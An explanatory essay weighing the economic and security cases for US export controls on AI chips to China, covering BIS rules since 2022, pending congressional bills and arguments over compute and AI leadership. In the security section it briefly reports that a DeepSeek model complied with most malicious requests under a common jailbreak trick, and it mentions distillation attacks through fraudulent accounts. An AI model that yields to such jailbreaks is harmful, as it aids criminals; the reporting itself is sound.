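# AI chip export controls: the economic case, the security case and the trade-off between them

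## What the controls restrict and what each case counts

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. An export control is a rule that forbids selling a product or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Critics argue that they deprive American firms of a large market and achieve little. Defenders reply that computing power matters so much to AI, and AI to national power, that the controls are worth the lost sales. The rules have changed direction more than once, and as of December 2026 Congress is close to writing some of them into law.

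### AI chips and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units, which descend from video-game graphics chips and perform thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H20, H200 and Blackwell chips, listed from least to most powerful, matter most in this dispute. AMD, another American firm, sells the MI325X, and the Chinese company Huawei sells the Ascend line. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, distinguishes between using such chips for training, which builds a model by processing vast amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for its users.

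A rough calculation shows why training a large language model takes so many chips. A language model is a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers using fragments of text called tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per number per token. Training a model of one trillion numbers on 20 trillion tokens would then take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so a single chip would need some 9,500 years. Forty thousand chips would finish in about three months. Inference takes fewer operations per token, but it is repeated for every query, and developers' experiments use still more computing power.

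In AI, "compute" means the computing power available to train, run and experiment with models. It depends on the number of chips as well as their quality, so a country with weaker chips can partly compensate by connecting more of them, though this takes more electricity and engineering work.

The US government can restrict access to AI computing power because the supply chain for advanced chips depends on a small number of companies. American companies dominate the design of these chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them with equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch firms, including ASML, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. American law applies directly to the designers, and also to some foreign sales, because foreign toolmakers rely on American technology. China has its own chip designers, which lag according to Khawam, but its more serious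 problem is that its factories cannot make as many advanced chips as its AI companies want. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser who favours strict controls, calls this "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI".

### How a control works

A chip control begins with a performance threshold. BIS scores a chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The main threshold since 2023 has been 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fall below that limit, and it scores about 2,400. A second measure, performance density, divides the score by the chip's area, which stops a seller from escaping the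 rule by selling larger numbers of smaller chips.

A chip that crosses the threshold can still be sold if BIS grants the exporter a licence. BIS almost always refuses applications it reviews under a "presumption of denial", but it may approve those under "case-by-case review", usually with conditions. An administration can therefore open or close the Chinese market by changing the review policy, without changing the technical threshold.

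Controls can also apply to specific buyers. American firms need a licence to supply companies on the BIS Entity List, whatever the country of delivery. However, companies can create subsidiaries faster than officials can list them. McGuire (2025), a former White House official who wants tighter controls, argued on these grounds in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that lists of firms cannot keep pace with China's building programme, and that only country-wide rules on equipment would.

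Controls on chipmaking equipment work on a different timescale from controls on chips. If BIS blocks a shipment of H200s, China has less compute this year. If ASML cannot deliver a lithography machine, a Chinese factory makes fewer or worse chips until it gets that machine or a substitute. The equipment controls also require cooperation from allies, which the chip controls mostly do not, because the Dutch and Japanese governments have their own licensing systems and their own firms' interests to consider. The chip controls depend on the equipment controls, since a ban on selling chips accomplishes little if Chinese factories can fill the gap.

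### The rules since 2022

The first package, in October 2022, covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and later rounds added more devices, design tools and machines, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The 2022 threshold was based on both calculation speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated as fast as before but had slower links.

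BIS closed that gap with an update that took effect in November 2023. It changed the technical parameters, required exporters to notify the government of some sales just under the new threshold, and exempted certain chips for consumer products, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The update also introduced a licence requirement for chips going to firms that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent, even when the chips are delivered to a subsidiary in a third country. BIS repeated in May 2026 that this rule remains fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

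In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which extended licensing well beyond China. The rule was meant to keep advanced chips and models from hostile users while letting countries and companies that accepted security conditions have large clusters. Most of its requirements were due to bind exporters from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but that month the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce them. Greenberg Traurig describes this as a decision not to enforce parts of the rule, which is narrower than the repeal it is often called.

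US policy towards China then changed several times. The administration banned sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue, which the US government collects as a tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines the legal basis for this arrangement. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy H20s and to pause their H200 orders. Khawam writes that it later gave large firms conditional approval, while reportedly requiring them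 to buy domestic chips as well.

The most recent BIS rule concerns chips that never enter China. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres through remote access. Since 19 November 2026 a licence requirement has covered advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster set out that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*

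### Three bills in the defence act

All the controls described so far came from the executive branch, which is why they could change so quickly. Congress is now trying to write part of the policy into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the Pentagon and that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text, more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December 2026, and that the House could vote on it the same week. The AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, all chip bills, are included in the text. None of the three was law as of 9 December.

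McGuire told Reuters that the December text of the AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The ban would change little at first, since Blackwell sales to China are already off limits. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement of the Senate version by the advocacy group FDD Action, presents the bill as putting President Trump's own prohibition into law. The president would no longer be free to lift that prohibition, the way he lifted the one on the H200.

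Faisal (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. Congress would find this power hard to use. Khawam, who studied the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, traces the power to the law on arms sales. Congress must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales over the decades, but none has stopped a sale. Khawam expects the effect to come earlier and less formally, when committee staff ask questions and an administration has to defend a sale in public. The January version would also have exempted trusted American cloud companies from some licensing when they install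 chips in friendly countries.

The Chip Security Act aims to curb smuggling by having the Commerce Department require some means of checking that an exported chip is still where it should be. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allowed several methods, including software or hardware tracking and periodic on-site audits, and gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, points out that if inspectors come on a predictable schedule, a smuggler can hide the evidence before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors give short notice.

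The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes the original April version as an attempt to tighten American controls and bring the Netherlands and Japan into line with them. Lawmakers have since softened it. Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to align their rules, and that firms such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them, as negotiators had earlier considered. These machines need constant maintenance and spare parts. McGuire said even the softened text would ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today.

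Some caution about the outcome is warranted, because negotiators dropped a related measure from last year's defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. That measure, the GAIN AI Act, had passed the Senate and would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. This time the politics favour the sponsors. In early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced hostile questioning in Congress over chip smuggling and his relationship with a former executive of a customer under US investigation. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) credits the hearing with bringing lawmakers behind the package. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution doubted that Trump could veto a defence bill that funds his other priorities.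 Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that China's embassy objected in July, when the plan to attach the three bills became known, to what it called "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

### What each case counts

The economic case against the controls counts what American firms and the US Treasury lose: sales, profit, research spending, jobs, market share and tax. These overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the loss. If, to use invented figures, Nvidia loses the sale of a $100 chip that would have cost $40 to make, its sales fall by $100 but it is only $60 worse off. The lost tax comes out of that $60, as does any research the sale would have paid for. Much of the other $40 would have gone to TSMC and other suppliers, many of them abroad. If factories cannot keep up with demand, another customer may buy the chip, and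 then the loss is close to nothing. The Senate's AI Overwatch bill reflects the same concern about supply, and would require the Commerce Department to certify that a sale to China does not leave American buyers short.

Lost market share is harder to price because the loss lies in the future. A Chinese developer who has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may not come back to Nvidia when the rules relax, and Huawei can spend the extra revenue on a better chip. American companies also have different interests, since chipmakers profit from selling to China while AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would use the hardware. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". A complete economic account would include American AI developers' gains and losses as well as Nvidia's revenue.

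The security case counts relative capability and the chance of harm. Relative capability is a ratio, so a small increase in sales can change it a lot. Suppose American buyers install ten units of new compute in a year and Chinese buyers install one. Counting only that year's new chips, the American compute advantage is 10 to 1. An American firm then exports one more unit to China. The advantage falls to 5 to 1 if factories can make an extra unit, or to 4.5 to 1 if the unit comes out of the American supply. The firm's sales grow by a tenth at most, while the advantage falls by half or more.

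Defenders of the controls usually argue that more compute for China shortens the American lead, meaning the time by which the best American AI models are ahead of China's, and that a shorter lead raises the probability of harm, such as a Chinese military advantage built on AI. Each of these two claims needs its own evidence. If the argument holds, the result is what economists call a security externality, which is harm to national security that neither the buyer nor the seller bears. Nvidia and Alibaba have no reason to account for that harm in the price they agree on, and this is the standard justification for government intervention in the sale.

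If the controls cost the United States *C* and lower the probability of a harm of size *H* by Δ*p*, they are worth having when Δ*p* × *H* exceeds *C*. There is a trade-off only if the controls both cost something and reduce the risk. Controls that cost something without reducing the risk are a waste, and there is no reason to reject controls that reduce it at no cost.

Some of the best-known participants in effect deny that there is a trade-off. David Sacks, as the White House official for AI policy, defended chip sales by arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which preserves American leverage, than for controls to push China into building its own. His worry is that Chinese chips will replace American ones, whether because of US controls or Chinese policy. If Sacks is right, Δ*p* may be zero or even negative over the long run, and the United States loses both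 money and security through the controls. FDD Action starts instead from the premise that demand for advanced chips already exceeds supply, so American customers would buy whatever China could not, and *C* would be small.

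## The economic case against the controls

Shortly before BIS issued its first package of export controls, a commentary in Fortune (2022) identified two assumptions behind such controls: that they would keep the technology from their targets, and that the United States could accept the cost. Economic critics doubt both. They also think the two are connected, because chip companies use revenue from current chips to design new ones, and a country that gives up that revenue may end up with a weaker chip industry and less security.

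The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has made this case for years. Its president, Robert Atkinson, repeated it in a statement carried by Semiconductor Digest when BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Jensen Huang has argued it most often and has the most to gain. *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, points out that his company has billions of dollars at stake. The smuggling scandal has since damaged his standing. But the mechanism can be assessed without relying on Huang, and ITIF has quantified it.

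### Fixed costs and the size of the market

Chips are expensive to design, but each additional copy is comparatively cheap to make. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* cites a McKinsey estimate that designing a chip for a 5-nanometre process costs about $540 million, against $175 million for the older 10-nanometre generation. A firm spends this money before it sells any chips, and the more it sells, the lower the design cost per chip.

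ITIF gives the example of an invented firm that spends $400,000 up front and $10,000 on each unit, and sells its units for about $14,500. Each sale contributes $4,500 towards the upfront cost, so the firm breaks even at 89 units. It makes $50,000 if it sells 100 units, but loses $62,500 if export controls limit it to 75. A chip firm also has to pay for its next product, and if this firm sets aside 20 per cent of revenue for research, each unit contributes only $1,600 and it needs 250 sales to break even.

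Now suppose the firm sells 300 units and then loses a third of those sales, which is roughly China's share of world chip sales according to ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023). At 300 units it can spend $870,000 on research and still make a profit of $80,000. At 200 units it can spend at most $500,000 on research without making a loss, a cut of 43 per cent after a 33 per cent fall in sales.

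The firm's next chip is then worse than it would have been, so it sells fewer units and funds even less research. ITIF calls this a "death spiral" and thinks the ban on chip sales to Russia is a poor precedent because Russia made up less than 1 per cent of the market. The firm also loses feedback from its Chinese customers. If those customers turn to Huawei, Huawei gets the feedback and production experience, and the revenue funds Chinese research instead of American research.

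How far the spiral goes depends on the firm's finances. ITIF's firm is barely profitable, whereas a firm with wide margins can keep up its research by paying its shareholders less. But critics also argue that the controls can reduce research even at a firm with plenty of cash. A company decides whether to develop a chip based on what it expects the chip to earn, and a chip it can't sell in China will earn less, so some projects that would have been worthwhile in a larger market will not go ahead. This effect is strongest if the company expects the controls to last and has no fast-growing demand elsewhere.

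The argument also assumes that a blocked sale to China reduces the firm's total sales. While chips are scarce, a chip that does not go to China goes to another buyer, and that sale still helps pay for the design. The controls reduce scale only when factories have spare capacity, when they would have expanded to serve China, or when the firm has built a product for China that it cannot easily sell to anyone else. The H20 was such a product, and its ban in April 2025 cost Nvidia a reported $5.5 billion.

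### Developers who do not come back

Even if Nvidia can sell every chip to another buyer, sales outside China do not keep Chinese programmers on its software. Programmers control Nvidia's chips through a platform called CUDA, and over the years they have built a lot of code, tools and habits around it. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that this community of developers was the most important thing to his company. He compared CUDA to x86 and ARM, two families of processor design that are hard to displace because so much software depends on them. By his count, about half of the world's AI developers are in China.

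Huang's worry about these developers extends to markets outside China. Without Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers rewrite their software for Huawei's and tune their AI models to run best on them. Many Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. Companies in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia adopt these models and buy Chinese hardware because the models run best on it. Nvidia then loses customers in countries where it was always free to sell. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, released a model on Huawei chips first. He believes that this process has begun. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* quotes him as saying that the policy "has already largely backfired".

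Patel objected that Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so switching cannot be that hard. Huang answered that it takes a lot of work, and that customers in poorer countries will want whatever runs well without modification. Both are probably right, but about different users. A leading AI developer can afford engineers to move its software between chips, while a hospital or a small company usually cannot. Software dependence is therefore a good reason to expect Nvidia to keep ordinary customers, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep China's best AI developers, who matter most to the security case.

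Patel also pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without preventing the rise of strong local competitors. Huang replied that developers cannot switch computing platforms as easily as drivers can switch car brands. He may be underestimating Beijing, which has already told Chinese companies not to buy H20s. If the Chinese government is willing to order its firms off CUDA however much that hurts them, they would have left eventually even without the controls. The economic case against the controls is strongest if Beijing would have tolerated Nvidia for a long time and the controls changed its mind.

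### Costs beyond the lost sale

The frequent rule changes have themselves been costly. Paul Triolo, who leads on technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, points out in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that Nvidia's two redesigns for China were expensive and that the government later restricted both. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* adds that such reversals punish companies that follow the rules and give foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

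There is some evidence that the caution spreads. Drawing on a New York Fed study, *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that affected American firms avoided even Chinese partners that faced no restrictions, and did not form new relationships in allied countries either. Customers can respond in two ways, which CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* calls designing out and designing around. A Chinese manufacturer designs out an American component by buying a similar one elsewhere, and designs around it by inventing a product that does not need it.

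Compliance costs money as well. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on export controls, and developed technology to detect smuggling. He did not say what these measures cost. Nvidia can afford them, but a compliance department is another fixed cost, which is a heavier burden for a small exporter.

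The controls can reduce or increase sales by companies in allied countries. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, run factories in China and need American permission to bring in advanced equipment. Triolo argues that this has held back memory production just when AI data centres need more of it. Where an ally does not copy an American rule, its firms can take the business. In 2023, American companies could not sell China some equipment for testing chips, while Japanese companies could. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by Trelysa Long, models a complete break with the Chinese market, which goes far beyond the present rules. It estimates that Chinese firms would pick up only about an eighth of the lost American sales, with most of the rest going to firms in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan. Losing a sale to Samsung instead of Huawei may be better for American security,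 though it is no better for the American company. This security benefit hardly applies to AI chips, because no allied company makes a close substitute for Nvidia's and Huawei is the company most likely to gain the sales.

China can also retaliate. ITIF cites China's ban on the American company Micron's memory chips and its restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. Triolo adds that since 4 April 2025 Beijing has required licences to export seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which go into missile guidance systems. He blames the chip controls, but the timing suggests that the sweeping tariffs President Trump had announced two days earlier were at least part of the cause.

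In an earlier essay for The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo put the cost of the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. He named many of the companies affected but did not break the figure down, so it is hard to tell how much of it is counted twice or would have been lost anyway. He also describes a loss that does not show up in any company's accounts. The rules forced American firms to withdraw staff from Chinese chip factories, so those firms now know much less about how quickly China is progressing.

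### Why critics expect little security in return

Critics doubt that the controls keep the chips out of China. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that chipmaking machines are heavy, few and difficult to install, whereas factories produce chips by the million and smugglers can hide them inside ordinary equipment. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to trick TSMC into making two million components for its Ascend processors. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December that he believed smuggling was happening.

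Smuggling weakens both the security case for the controls and the economic case against them. Somebody paid Nvidia for each smuggled chip, and each one keeps a Chinese developer on CUDA. If the controls leaked completely, they would cost American chipmakers very little. Controls that leak only partly still have some benefit. In *Back & Forth 5*, a written debate hosted by CSIS, Marco Macchiavelli raises circumvention as one of several doubts about the controls. His opponents, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, reply that Chinese AI developers were paying double the market price for smuggled chips, which means they got fewer chips for the same money.

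The second doubt concerns China's determination to make its own chips. ITIF points out that Beijing wants at least 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by the end of the decade, and that it set up large state investment funds for the industry in 2014 and 2019, before the 2022 controls, and again in 2024. Critics usually add that the controls have sped this effort up. According to Quartz, Huang told reporters in 2025 that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster.

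These two claims are in tension, because the more certain it is that China would have replaced American chips anyway, the less of the lost market can be blamed on the controls. ITIF reasonably answers that even a temporary market is worth years of revenue. On this view, the controls cost the United States the sales it would have made before China caught up.

The controls would also reduce American leverage over China. If China relies on American chips, the United States can threaten to cut off the supply if China attacks a neighbour. Both ITIF and Macchiavelli, a finance professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, count the loss of that threat against the controls. However, the threat is useful only if Washington saves it for a crisis, and until then Chinese companies can stockpile chips and train models on them.

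Critics also question how much military value the chips have. In 2023 ITIF cited the Rand Corporation's finding that most weapons systems do not use the kinds of chip under control. Triolo, writing in early 2026, saw no evidence that any military was using generative AI in a way that could decide a war. He also complains that no one carried out a cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 package. That is a fair criticism of how officials made the decision, but it does not show that the benefit is small. The relevant danger has also shifted since ITIF wrote about weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Such a model can run in a data centre, so the danger exists even if weapons contain no advanced chips.

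### How much control critics would keep

Few of these critics want to sell China everything. ITIF supports keeping advanced AI chips out of Chinese military systems but objects to closing the whole commercial market. It also supports restricting the most advanced chipmaking equipment when allies take part, arguing that equipment is easier to control than the chips it makes. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, writing for CSIS, accept withholding the most advanced chips, but only as a short-term measure that cannot replace heavy investment in American research. Huang argues that Americans should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers, and that Nvidia should compete for the rest of the world.

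Triolo would go further. He proposes a threshold that rises as technology advances, and suggests setting it at Nvidia's Rubin generation, due in 2026, or even at Feynman, due in 2028. Either threshold would allow sales of Blackwell chips, which Congress is now trying to ban by law. He would also lift all the controls on memory chips. He wants American toolmakers to keep their access to China, because every Chinese factory that cannot buy American machines gives Chinese toolmakers a chance to improve theirs. ITIF and Triolo therefore agree about most chip sales but disagree about chipmaking equipment.

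Anyone who accepts even a narrow control accepts that a security gain can justify a lost sale. ITIF, for example, supports controls on chipmaking equipment while acknowledging that they impose real costs on American and allied toolmakers. The remaining dispute is over how large the security gains and lost sales are. When Patel argued that any additional compute helps China build better models, Huang asked him to acknowledge that any additional sale helps the American technology industry. Both statements can be true, and the critics' case holds only if the additional compute does little harm.

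Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and opposes the controls altogether, avoids that comparison in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* by denying that there is much harm to prevent. He regards AI as an information system with mostly civilian uses rather than a weapon, and says its development cannot be a race because it has no finish line. He suspects that leading American AI companies support the controls to protect themselves from foreign competitors. As a precedent, he cites the American attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s, which the government gave up under pressure from business and civil society. He thinks those restrictions would have left the internet less secure. But anyone with a copy of encryption software can make another, which is not true of an advanced AI chip.

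## The security case for the controls

Shortly before BIS issued the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser explained the thinking behind them in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). Sullivan said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough in advanced logic and memory chips, where the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

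Under a sliding scale, BIS lets China buy a better chip whenever American firms release a new one, so the gap stays about the same, while a fixed threshold lets it grow. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, notes in CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that the 2022 rules banned chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip. American chips have improved greatly since then, but the limit for China did not rise with them until the H200 decision. Triolo's proposal to raise the threshold with each generation would restore the sliding scale.

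Sullivan used "as large as possible" to describe a lead in chips, and others have since applied the phrase to AI itself. It favors a larger lead but sets no limit on how much officials should give up to extend that lead by a month. In early 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* still listed the desired end state of the controls, and the measure of their success, as unresolved.

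The aim of the controls has support in both parties. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, told a House committee in January 2026 that denying adversaries AI compute was a matter of national security. He then said he had copied the words from the Trump administration, which was loosening the controls that week.

### The premises

Defenders put the argument in different ways, but most of them rely on some or all of these steps:

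1. Compute is the scarcest input to AI.
2. China cannot make enough of it.
3. More compute yields better models, more research and more AI systems at work.
4. Advanced AI gives a country military, cyber and intelligence power.
5. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can grow.
6. Therefore a few years of denial may matter more than decades of sales.

### Why compute is the bottleneck

McGuire concentrates on chips because he sees no comparable American advantage elsewhere. In his view, China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) agrees about talent, data and energy but adds that Chinese developers are short of revenue and capital. If so, they might not be able to afford all the chips they were allowed to buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects Beijing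 to help. Its paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) assumes state subsidies of up to $15 billion for H200 purchases.

The best evidence that China is short of chips comes from China itself. CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* notes that the head of DeepSeek and China's premier, Li Qiang, have both publicly called the lack of chips a constraint. These statements are fairly credible because they contradict Beijing's message of self-reliance, and because a Chinese executive who wanted Washington to drop the controls would do better to call them useless.

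China's factories cannot fill the gap because they lack the best tools. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has struggled to move past the generation of technology used to make the A100. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* cites rough industry estimates that only 30 to 50 per cent of the advanced chips on a Chinese wafer work, against more than 90 per cent at allied factories. China also struggles to make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. McGuire calculated that even on generous assumptions Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

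### From compute to better models

In January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent on news that DeepSeek had trained a model close to the best American ones for a reported $6 million. DeepSeek's result seemed to refute the idea that compute decides who leads in AI, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it made the controls more important.

Amodei's argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve smoothly as developers use more compute to train them. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If someone then finds a way to train twice as efficiently, a $5 million model would score 40 per cent. Amodei observes that companies put such savings into a better model, spending as much as before or more.

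Suppose one country has ten times the other's compute budget, and their AI models score 60 and 40. If both countries become ten times more efficient and each tenfold increase still adds 20 points, the models score 80 and 60, and the country with less compute is still 20 points behind. It catches up only if it keeps the efficiency improvement to itself or if extra compute stops producing better scores.

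Amodei also argued that DeepSeek's results were on trend. By his guess, the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months old. DeepSeek also reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia processors worth about $1 billion, which he put within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had. He expected the controls to make a difference later, when the best models needed millions of chips.

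On Amodei's figures, if costs fall fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute should reach any given level roughly 20 months later. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", which suggests a smaller gap. The company says this is because Chinese developers smuggle chips, rent them in foreign data centres and use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, which it calls distillation attacks. That may well be right, but the same facts also fit the view that compute matters less than Amodei thinks because good ideas spread quickly. If he is right, the American lead should widen as the US government closes these routes. The licence requirement for overseas data centres, in force since November 2026, will be an early test of this prediction.

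Compute has uses beyond training. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models. He also describes a commercial loop in which more chips lead to better products, more revenue and more money for research. IFP adds that chips matter for deployment, because a country with more of them can let each model reason for longer and can run more agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. A compute advantage would therefore matter even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, because the United States could put more models to work.

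### From better models to power

American Compass bases its security case largely on the stated aims of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Chinese strategists describe modernisation as a move from mechanised to networked and finally to "intelligentized" forces, which use AI throughout. The Pentagon reports Chinese research on missile guidance, target detection and drone swarms. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, Beijing also draws on private firms and universities for military work, so defenders of the controls doubt that a chip sold to a civilian company will stay out of military use. In FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), Pottinger compares selling China chips to selling it advanced weapons, a comparison that depends on this point.

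This is good evidence of intent but weaker evidence of effect, because plans and research programmes do not show how much worse a Chinese drone swarm would perform with fewer American chips. Anthropic reports that the PLA is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and support cyber operations, which is closer to evidence of effect.

The cyber case is stronger. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, the model it had held back from general release, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American systems before anyone repaired them. In cybersecurity, even a few months' lead is valuable because whoever is ahead can use the time to fix their own software or attack other people's.

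Besides war, Anthropic's paper discusses repression, warning that AI could free authoritarian rulers from their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression. It also warns of carelessness about safety. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese developers often publish their models for anyone to download and modify, so a stronger Chinese model could help criminals and terrorists as well as the Chinese state.

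Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip safety work, and that a large American lead would make talks with China more productive. The second claim is doubtful, because a government that believes its rival is trying to hold it back may see little reason to cooperate.

### How a lead could grow

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that because AI helps to improve AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (*Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026).

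As an invented example, suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, but each generation speeds up work on its successors, so the next takes six months and the two after that take three months each. China follows the same path a year behind. After 12 months the United States is one generation ahead. After 24 months it has completed four generations and China one, so the same one-year lead now amounts to three generations. If China has less compute, the lead in time also grows, because its researchers can run fewer experiments and take longer over each generation. Copying and espionage would reduce the lead in time.

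Amodei built his case on this possibility. In January 2025 he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips too, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China would then direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its larger industrial base, pull ahead. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. He was not sure that this "unipolar" world would last, but thought a temporary lead might become a durable one. He said he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance while letting China share in AI's medical and scientific benefits.

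All this assumes that the controls can keep China from getting millions of chips. Amodei argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but not $10 billion or $100 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move. SemiAnalysis's estimate that there are more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China casts doubt on that. If each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, smugglers have already moved roughly a million.

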